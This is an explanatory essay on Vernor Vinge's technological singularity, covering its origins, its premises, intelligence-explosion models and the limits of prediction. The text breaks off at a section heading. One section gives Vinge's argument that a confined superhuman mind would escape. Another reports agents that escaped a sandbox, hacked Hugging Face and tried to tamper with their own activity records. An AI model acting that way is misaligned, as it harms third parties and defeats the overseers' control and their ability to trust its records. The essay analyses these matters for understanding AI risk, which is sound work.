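# Vernor Vinge's technological singularity and the event-horizon analogy for rapid social change

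## What the technological singularity is and where the term came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and human affairs break with the past as a result. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician, computer scientist and novelist, named the idea in 1982 and set it out most fully in 1993. He argued that people living before the event could not foresee life after it. The name comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point where the usual rules stop working. Popular accounts often also compare it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing.

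Vinge (1944 to 2024) taught at San Diego State University until 2000 and wrote mostly during summers and Christmas breaks. Three of his novels won the Hugo Award, the best-known prize in science fiction. Blaschke opened *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview, by asking about the singularity, as every interviewer did. Vinge said that people would very likely be able, in the fairly near future, to create beings smarter than humans in every way that we think of humans as smart and creative. He described the world after that change as "intrinsically unknowable" to anyone living before it.

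Vinge's idea of the technological singularity combines a forecast about superhuman intelligence with a claim about what people can know. Superhuman intelligence means a mind, or a system of minds and machines, that surpasses humans in every intellectual and creative respect. The claim about knowledge, which this report calls the prediction limit, is that people cannot foresee what happens once superhuman intelligence exists.

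Vinge used "unknowable" to mean something stronger than "surprising". Every big invention has had consequences that nobody expected, but people could make sense of them once they arrived. In a 2012 interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he imagined a time machine that brings Mark Twain to the twenty-first century. Twain would need a day or two of explanation to understand the modern world, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought that after the singularity, unaided humans would be in the goldfish's position.

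Artificial intelligence is only one possible route to the singularity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. When Marshall, in *time will tell*, asked him for definitions about two decades later, Vinge had added a fifth, in which the world's embedded microprocessors jointly become a mind. He now defined the singularity briefly as "the rise of superhuman intelligence via technology".

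### From a conversation to a name

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technological change through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing. After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life. He wrote that the trend seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

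This sentence is Ulam's summary, though later writers often treat it as a quotation from von Neumann. Ulam put quotation marks around the sentence just before it, as von Neumann's own words, but not around this one. He also did not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men came up with "singularity". Vinge assumed that von Neumann did, which is probably right, but the attribution rests on one sentence that Ulam wrote from memory.

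The phrase also has a technical meaning that both men knew. In the theory of complex functions, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value. On the next page Ulam wrote that von Neumann's immense knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation is a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is first known, and no such extension can include an essential singularity. The metaphor may therefore have been quite exact, treating history as a curve that a clever enough observer can continue up to a point where the method fails. It may also have been just mathematicians' shop talk, and Ulam did not indicate which.

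The statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause for the break. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. He pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. He called the resulting feedback an "intelligence explosion". Vinge seems to have come across Good's paper only after reaching similar ideas in his fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), about a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters raise to a human level, touched on what might follow from the technique.

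Vinge first used the term "singularity" in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie-Mellon University. The panel also included the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. Thirty years later, Vinge told Lightspeed that the word probably came to him while he was speaking, because the situation seemed "a little bit like with a black hole", from which an outsider can get only a few kinds of information. Other people had been discussing superhuman intelligence since at least the 1950s, and he thought the name was the only thing he said that day that made a difference.

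Vinge introduced the name in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the popular science magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the central passage in its entry for *singularity*. Vinge wrote that humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then have reached a point as impossible to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Much of the passage is about the problem this creates for novelists, who cannot honestly extrapolate to an interstellar future if they expect such a transition. Vinge thought that a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

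Some reference pages date this column ten years too late. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, for example, gives January 1993, probably through confusion with Vinge's better-known paper of that year. The correct year is clearly 1983. The paper cites the column as *Omni*, January 1983, page 10, and Vinge listed it under 1983 in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The error matters a little because it places the column after the novel that grew out of the same idea.

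That novel is *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). A review of it, *Murder in deep time* (2009), credits the book with introducing the singularity, though the column had already done so. Its characters have spent long periods sealed inside "bobbles", force fields in which time stands still, and they come out to find the Earth empty of other people. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) recounts how they piece together the last years before the disappearance and find that innovations that once took years were arriving in months, then in days, until the record stops. The survivors describe the event as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", models that lie beyond human intelligence. This let Vinge write about life before and after the singularity without depicting the event itself. In an afterword, he predicted that a real singularity would come within his readers' lifetimes.

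Most later discussion goes back to Vinge's 1993 paper, which he presented on 30 and 31 March at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly altered version that winter. In the paper, Vinge turned a novelist's difficulty into a general argument. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He also quoted Ulam and Good at length as predecessors.

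### Where Vinge parted from von Neumann

After quoting Ulam's sentence, Vinge disagreed with it. He wrote that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of ordinary progress, not the creation of minds greater than human ones. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he argued, there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He had in mind Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist who in 1969 predicted a comfortable golden age in which progress ends. Stent had conceded that the arrival of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his forecast, and Vinge used this concession in his argument.

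In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge still distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. He acknowledged that they shared the idea of a future too advanced to know, but said von Neumann attributed this to how far technology had advanced, while he attributed it to technology that "creates something that is smarter than human".

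Evidence that technical change is speeding up bears directly on von Neumann's idea, but only indirectly on Vinge's. If human researchers with ordinary tools doubled the pace of invention every decade until nobody could keep up, that would fit von Neumann's idea as Ulam described it, but it would not be a singularity in Vinge's sense. Vinge's singularity would occur if a laboratory built a superhuman mind, even if this happened during a decade of unremarkable economic growth and could not have been predicted from long-run trends in technical progress.

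Von Neumann may have had thinking machines in mind. Vinge wrote only that it "appears" he did not, and he was right to hedge, since the only record of the remark is one sentence, paraphrased by Ulam, that does not mention them. Ulam also recorded that von Neumann spent much of his last working years on a theory of automata, which he did not live to finish.

Other people soon blurred the line between Vinge's idea and von Neumann's. In a story by Marc Stiegler that *Analog* published in 1989, six years after Vinge's column, a character explains the singularity as a time when the rate of change is so great that the effort to keep up will overwhelm us. This is von Neumann's idea under Vinge's term. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry likewise describes technology that accelerates "off the map", and it mentions people who think some version of the event has already happened, since earlier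 generations could not have predicted a life lived through the internet and mobile phones. That does not count by Vinge's definition, because someone from an earlier generation, such as Mark Twain, would have understood this life within a day or two.

### What the borrowed words mean

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved. In the familiar kind, the function grows without limit, as 1/*x* does when *x* shrinks towards zero. Kelly (2010) used this definition in *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Vinge that first ran in *Wired* in the mid-1990s, describing a singularity as the point where a function "goes infinite". Vinge didn't dispute the definition, but his reply didn't depend on anything becoming infinite. He called his own claim "very narrow" and said that if people make machines as smart as humans, smarter ones will soon follow, and things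 beyond that point are unknowable.

He made this explicit in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005. Vinge (2005) drew one analogy with mathematics, where a singularity is a place where some regularity property is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The absolute value of *x* is a simple example. Its graph is a V, and at the bottom the slope jumps from −1 to +1, though nothing there is infinite. He drew a second analogy with physics, where a singularity is a place where the rules profoundly change, so that what lies beyond is harder to know or predict than what came before. He also offered a third definition, "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism", with a smiley. He gave this explanation more than twenty years after the panel, so it may be tidier than his original thought, but it agrees with his 1983 column, which used the black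 hole for its impenetrability. The objection that nothing real can grow to infinity therefore doesn't apply to Vinge's use of the term.

In the talk, Vinge also distinguished between soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people might still disagree afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes days or hours; Vinge suggested under a hundred hours, with no obvious warning. The threshold is the point in history at which the singularity begins, or after which nobody can reverse it. It would be fairly sharp in a hard takeoff, but a soft takeoff might have no threshold that everyone accepts.

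In physics, the standard example of a singularity lies at the centre of a black hole, where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that density and the curvature of space-time grow without limit. The theory stops giving usable answers there. Brand quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would both break down at such a point.

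An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from inside which no signal can reach a distant observer. In *Introducing the black hole*, Ruffini and Wheeler (1971) explained that no force can pull back a traveller who has crossed it, and that a distant observer sees only the first steps of the collapse that forms the hole, because signals from the later phases never get out.

Vinge's column compared the singularity with the centre of a black hole, but people now mostly compare it with the edge, or event horizon. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the stability of black holes and doubts that a runaway of machine intelligence is under way, gives two examples from heads of AI companies in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Elon Musk declared in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote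 that June that humanity was already past it. Klainerman takes the horizon in these remarks to mean a point of no return, which is different from a limit on what anyone can foresee, since either could exist without the other.

Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. At 7 percent a year, a quantity doubles about every ten years, however large it has become, and it never reaches infinity at any finite date. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the quantity's size, so the doublings get shorter. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. The end of that period is the blow-up date, at which the formula gives infinity and no longer describes anything real. When Vinge wrote in 1993 of "an exponential runaway", he was using "exponential"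 loosely, as most people do.

Fast change is also easily confused with accelerating change. Change is fast when a lot happens in a given time, and it accelerates when more happens in each period than in the one before. A society that adopts a hundred major inventions every decade is changing fast at a steady pace, while one that adopts ten, then twenty, then forty is accelerating, even though it starts out much slower. Whether change counts as accelerating can also depend on the measure. An economy that grows by 3 percent every year adds more goods each year than the last, but its growth rate stays flat, so observers can correctly call its growth either accelerating or steady. The doctrine known as "accelerating change" is the stronger claim that technology has long advanced at a rising pace and will continue to do so.

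## Vinge's argument, premise by premise

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his VISION-21 paper, ran his main claims together in a few paragraphs. They separate fairly cleanly into four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can create greater-than-human intelligence through technology.
2. Once such intelligence drives progress, progress will go much faster.
3. That progress will include still more intelligent successors, each arriving sooner than the last.
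4. Competition makes the process unstoppable, because anyone who holds back will lose to someone who doesn't.
5. Therefore the human era ends.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises so far, because people might still be in charge in a world full of minds far more intelligent than their own. Vinge noticed this gap and argued separately that nobody could keep such minds under control, so his case rests on five premises.

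### Can people make a greater-than-human mind?

Any one of Vinge's four routes (AI, networks, human-machine links and biology) would be enough to bring about the singularity, and having four gave him confidence that it would happen. But the routes are less independent than they look, because by his own account the first three all depend on better hardware. His forecast that the event would come between 2005 and 2030 also depends on it. The philosopher David Chalmers thought hardware was a poor guide to the timing. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010), he argued that the main bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

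Vinge thought the human-machine routes, which he called intelligence amplification, were probably much easier than pure AI, because improving minds that already work should be simpler than finding out what a mind is and then building one. He suggested teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, software that makes a group smarter than its members, and direct links into the brain. It is hard to tell when such a combination becomes superhuman. Vinge thought that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could already, in 1993, get top marks on any written intelligence test. If that pairing counted as superhuman, the singularity had happened before he gave the paper, which he plainly didn't believe. Chalmers used present-day humans as the baseline and counted people with brain implants as artificial systems. He suspected that enhancing a biological brain would be at best a first stage,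 since living tissue limits a mind's speed and perhaps its design.

The best-known arguments against machine minds come from the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, and Vinge cited both. Penrose started from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. He argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so human thought can't consist of following formal rules. But the mathematician knows it is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and nobody is in a position to know that about rules as complicated as a brain's. Penrose also believed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that even if this is true, people could in principle build an artificial system that uses the same processes, since Penrose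 still regarded the brain as a mechanism.

Mathematics is no longer a good example of something computers can't do. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. According to Li, Gao and colleagues in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute has described the problem as apparently settled. Human mathematicians may still have some insight that machines lack, but high-level mathematical research doesn't seem to depend on it.

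Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding any Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Vinge conceded too much to this argument when he wrote that, if it were valid, we might never see a singularity. Even if machines understood nothing, they could still design better machines. Chalmers made the same point by defining intelligence purely in terms of behaviour. On that definition, Searle could be entirely right about minds without refuting the premise.

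Chalmers also gave two positive arguments for human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should manage it faster. Neither argument shows that machines would surpass humans. Vinge had written only that there is "little doubt" that smarter machines would soon follow human-level ones. Chalmers argued that this depends on the method used to reach human level. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds, but getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent, and a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. A learning algorithm is different, because its makers can usually improve it and train it further. Today's AI systems come from learning algorithms,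 which supports Vinge on this point.

### Why a greater mind should speed up progress

Vinge supported the second premise by comparing the singularity with the rise of humans among the animals. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a machine that ran these mental trials much faster still would make the new era as different from the human past as humans are from lower animals.

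The comparison works best where thinking is the slow part. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time their tools changed very little, so a better brain was evidently not enough. Many trials also still have to happen in the physical world. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Someone still has to manufacture a vaccine, for example, and give it to people one at a time. AI research fits the comparison better because researchers run most of their experiments on computers. Vinge's claim about ever smarter successors may therefore be stronger than his claim about progress in general.

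Vinge also distinguished two ways of being superhuman. Weak superhumanity is a mind of human quality that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through a year of experience in about half a minute. Strong superhumanity is a difference in quality, which Vinge admitted was hard to describe. To show that speed alone wouldn't produce it, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He clearly expected the answer to be no.

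That is probably right about dogs, but weak superhumanity would still matter because humans record what they learn and build on it. A team of fast human-like researchers could live through a thousand years of work in about nine hours, which would transform any science that didn't have to wait for experiments. The weak kind would be enough for much faster progress, but Vinge needed the strong kind for his picture of an era that people can't imagine. He complained that many speculations about superintelligence considered only the weak kind.

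### Does intelligence feed on itself?

I. J. Good based his argument for an intelligence explosion on the premise that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at designing machines, among other tasks. Since people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could design one better than itself. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he thought it more likely than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

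This reasoning supports one step up, and repeating it supports a second, but it doesn't determine how large the steps are. Chalmers reconstructed the argument to show where step size enters it. He called a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others.

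The last step depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the total gain after a hundred generations is nearly 14,000-fold. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, every machine is still better than its maker, as Good said, but intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it started. Good's argument is compatible with both outcomes.

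Chalmers's evidence for proportionality was mostly one comparison. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that this samples a single, favourable moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right. The loop depends on skill at designing AI, which may not track general intelligence very closely.

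Chalmers had partly prepared for this by showing that the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence, provided that some capacity, such as programming, amplifies itself and brings other important abilities along with it. That avoids disputes about IQ but leaves open which abilities would follow. An explosion in programming ability would presumably bring some scientific ability with it, but it is much less clear that it would bring wisdom or the ability to make peace.

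Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had raised a related doubt in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011, in reply to Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software has to come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045, largely because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists understand, the more complicated the next level turns out to be.

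Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen had an answer, since a brain scan is of little use without knowing how the brain's parts behave. But developers have since made great progress by building systems from scratch that learn from data, without first working out how the brain works. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to Chan and colleagues. The brake Allen described slows understanding, and engineers have needed less understanding than he supposed. AI Impacts had already judged that he gave too little support for his claims about the pace of research for anyone to evaluate them.

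A more general obstacle, and one that is harder to avoid, is that research gets more difficult as it proceeds. Thorstad compared it to fishing in a pond without restocking, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. He argued that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so machine researchers would face it too. Economists have measured this decline in research productivity in many fields, and even a mild decline compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. His other objections include physical limits, such as energy and the size of atoms, and bottlenecks. For example, if nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated but the rest can't be reduced, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.

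Thorstad's remaining objection is that large increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing has come with linear growth in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in rating means exponential growth in odds. This illustrates Chalmers's earlier warning that whether an explosion occurs can depend on the units.

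Thorstad was also arguing against a stronger claim than Vinge's. He disputed that sustained growth would make machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but he allowed that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Vinge's singularity could begin with a jump of that size. A research process that ran only ten times faster would also satisfy Vinge's second premise, even if a bottleneck then kept it from speeding up further. The objections therefore weaken the case for a long runaway more than the case for a short one.

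### Measuring the returns to AI research

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on two things that researchers can try to measure: how much faster progress goes when there is more research effort, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues put them into one equation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of effective research labour. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

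Here λ measures the return on extra research labour, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as *A* rises. Suppose AI does all the research and the effective workforce grows in proportion to software quality. Replacing *E* with a multiple of *A* then makes the percentage growth rate of *A* proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate. If β is larger, progress continues but its percentage rate keeps falling. The ratio λ/β, which the authors call *r*, therefore has a critical value of 1.

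Their figures come from a study by Ho and Whitfill, which found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Averaging across the subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Li and colleagues calculate the ratio of λ to β as 1.386 and use it for illustration only. With these averages, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that progress would be more than ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year of progress at the present pace would then take about five weeks.

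The central estimates of *r* favour a runaway, but they are too uncertain to rule out a fade-out. The 90 percent intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies wholly above 1. If β stays at 1.01, an *r* of 0.73, the low end of the first interval, would make each doubling take about a fifth longer than the one before, and the explosion would fade out, while an *r* of 2.09, the high end, would make each doubling take less than half as long as the one before.

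The estimates may be too high or too low. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6, which is odd in a field where people duplicate each other's work, so the figure may partly reflect something else. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out gains from improving a model after its initial training, which would make *r* too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the results in either direction.

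The equation also leaves out several things that could slow progress. Researchers need computing power to test ideas. If those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies seems to know whether they must. A few tasks that resist automation could also delay the rest, and training runs can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if each round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, AI could still improve faster than exponentially, but it would not blow up at a finite date as the simple formula predicts. Vinge's claim that successors arrive on shorter and shorter time scales therefore can't hold indefinitely, though it could hold for long enough to matter.

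Ord also suggests "labour explosion" as a more exact name when *A* stands for efficiency, as it does in much of this work, because the equation then describes a growing supply of the same kind of worker. Such growth is much closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity than to strong superhumanity. Chan and colleagues note that a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in researchers' quality would speed up the loop more than the equation predicts, but nobody has a good way to measure them.

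All of this assumes full automation, which hasn't happened. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains so far are too small for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This is evidence of how much of the work AI does, but not of *r*, which measures what the work yields. AI researchers remain divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

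### Could anyone stop it?

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. When Chalmers spoke at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to prevent greater-than-human AI, because trying would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Chalmers was less sure. He thought that a lack of motivation, in which he included deliberate prevention, was the most likely thing to stop a singularity, though he doubted that prevention could work indefinitely.

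States have held back from technologies that offered a military advantage. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to and while the Soviet Union was still a rival. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine have them, and South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. Many countries also restrict one of Vinge's own routes by forbidding changes to human embryos that children would inherit. After He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison, although China could have treated his work as a lead over its competitors.

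These cases refute the general rule that a ban only lets someone else develop the technology first, but they don't show that a ban on superhuman intelligence would hold. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which is the behaviour Vinge expected. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials that inspectors can track. AI also earns its owners money at every stage of development, which none of the three technologies did. The nearest equivalent to scarce uranium is probably the large data centre, and Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of data centres, limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and tools for checking that rivals comply. Their co-authors include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least some of the people competing to build AI think that governments could slow the race. Vinge's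 premise is plausible as a description of the incentives, but he stated it as a certainty, and the history doesn't support that.

### Why Vinge thought humans would lose control

Good predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought this was wishful. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison is not quite fair, since rabbits didn't design humans and had no say in what humans would want.

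Vinge had better arguments against particular methods of control. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and using their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out given years to think, which would be only a few minutes for the masters. This argument needs only weak superhumanity. The alternative is to build rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable, so competitors would favour the more dangerous versions. The claim about competitors relies on the competition premise and shares its weakness.

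A 2026 incident gives the confinement argument some support. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI set about 1,200 AI agents, isolated from one another, to work on hacking exercises. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The agents escaped an enclosure built by experts despite being far from superhuman in Vinge's sense, though a better enclosure might have held them.

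Humans might survive the end of the human era even if control fails. Vinge thought physical extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome, because minds of human quality might survive as components of larger ones, some of them doing only signal processing. In the most benign outcome he could imagine, humans would enhance themselves and become their own successors. Those who chose to stay as they were might be treated gently, and perhaps even given the appearance of being masters.

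## Three different claims made under one name

Vinge's case for the singularity combines three claims that other writers have defended separately: accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction limit. In his 1993 paper, he called the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the twentieth century. He also adopted Good's idea that intelligent machines would design more intelligent ones, and wrote that science fiction authors increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, so evidence for one may have no bearing on the rest.

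In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a similar set of three meanings, which Tyler reproduces in *The Singularity is Nonsense*: a time of extremely fast technical development, the creation of superhuman AI, and a date beyond which people can predict almost nothing. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Sandberg counted nine meanings in use and observed that Vinge's paper alone mixes several.

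### Yudkowsky's three schools

The best-known version of the distinction comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and advocate of the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools, giving each a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

The accelerating change school argues that people underestimate future change because they expect roughly as much as they have seen in their own lives. In its view, technological change leads to faster change. The strong form of the claim is that technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive. Yudkowsky listed the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil first among the school's advocates.

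Yudkowsky called Vinge's school the "event horizon" and listed only Vinge in it. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a future produced by better minds will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that only someone at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict its moves, a person would have to play as well as it did.

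Yudkowsky listed Good and himself as advocates of the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 1.1, a single improvement leads to about 117 new ones in the fiftieth round. If it is 0.9, the chain dies out after about ten improvements in all. Yudkowsky thought the average would be above one and that machines would become vastly more powerful than humans before reaching any physical limit.

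The label "event horizon" doesn't fit Vinge especially well, since his 1983 column compared the singularity with the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil (2006), by contrast, wrote in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that the metaphor refers to the event horizon, not to a point of infinity, and that seeing past it is difficult rather than impossible. A writer who uses the comparison may therefore not believe in the prediction limit.

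### Where the strong claims conflict

Kurzweil set out his position in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each stage of evolution or technology supplies better tools for making the next, so the pace of progress rises exponentially. When one technology, such as the vacuum tube, can no longer be improved much, another, such as the transistor, replaces it. Kurzweil expected machines to reach human level by about 2029 and the singularity to occur in 2045. He thought people would merge with their machines, and that growth rates would stay finite but become so extreme that they would "appear to rupture the fabric of human history" to anyone who had not merged.

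Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* calls this vaguer than the older sense, the arrival of machine superintelligence. That seems fair, because the definition doesn't mention any particular event, and the Industrial Revolution also transformed human life irreversibly.

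Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. He imagined a forecaster who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If superhuman AI arrives before then, the forecaster contradicts the strong prediction limit by claiming to know what happens in a world run by superhuman minds. The forecaster also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, because machines that do the engineering would make progress much faster than Moore's law predicts.

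An older calculation by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes, shows how large the second disagreement can be. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are AIs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Under Moore's law, speed would double twice in that time, a fourfold gain. Physical limits would stop the AIs' doublings at some finite speed, but the two forecasts would have diverged well before then.

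The intelligence explosion conflicts with the strong prediction limit, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. Saying that machine intelligence will rapidly increase to the limits of physics is a forecast about what happens after superhuman intelligence exists. According to the strong prediction limit, nobody can make such a forecast.

Smooth curves conflict with an unforeseeable future only if they are extended past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. A forecaster can use a curve to date that arrival and then stop, which is more or less what Vinge did when he extended the hardware trend to get his window of 2005 to 2030. Vinge expected superhuman machines to follow human-level ones quickly, but Kurzweil extended his curves sixteen years past human-level machines. This is consistent only if the prediction limit is false or much weaker than Vinge thought, and Kurzweil did hold that view.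 The two men used the same word and much of the same hardware data, but they disagreed about whether a curve is useful for prediction beyond the threshold.

### Three hard cases

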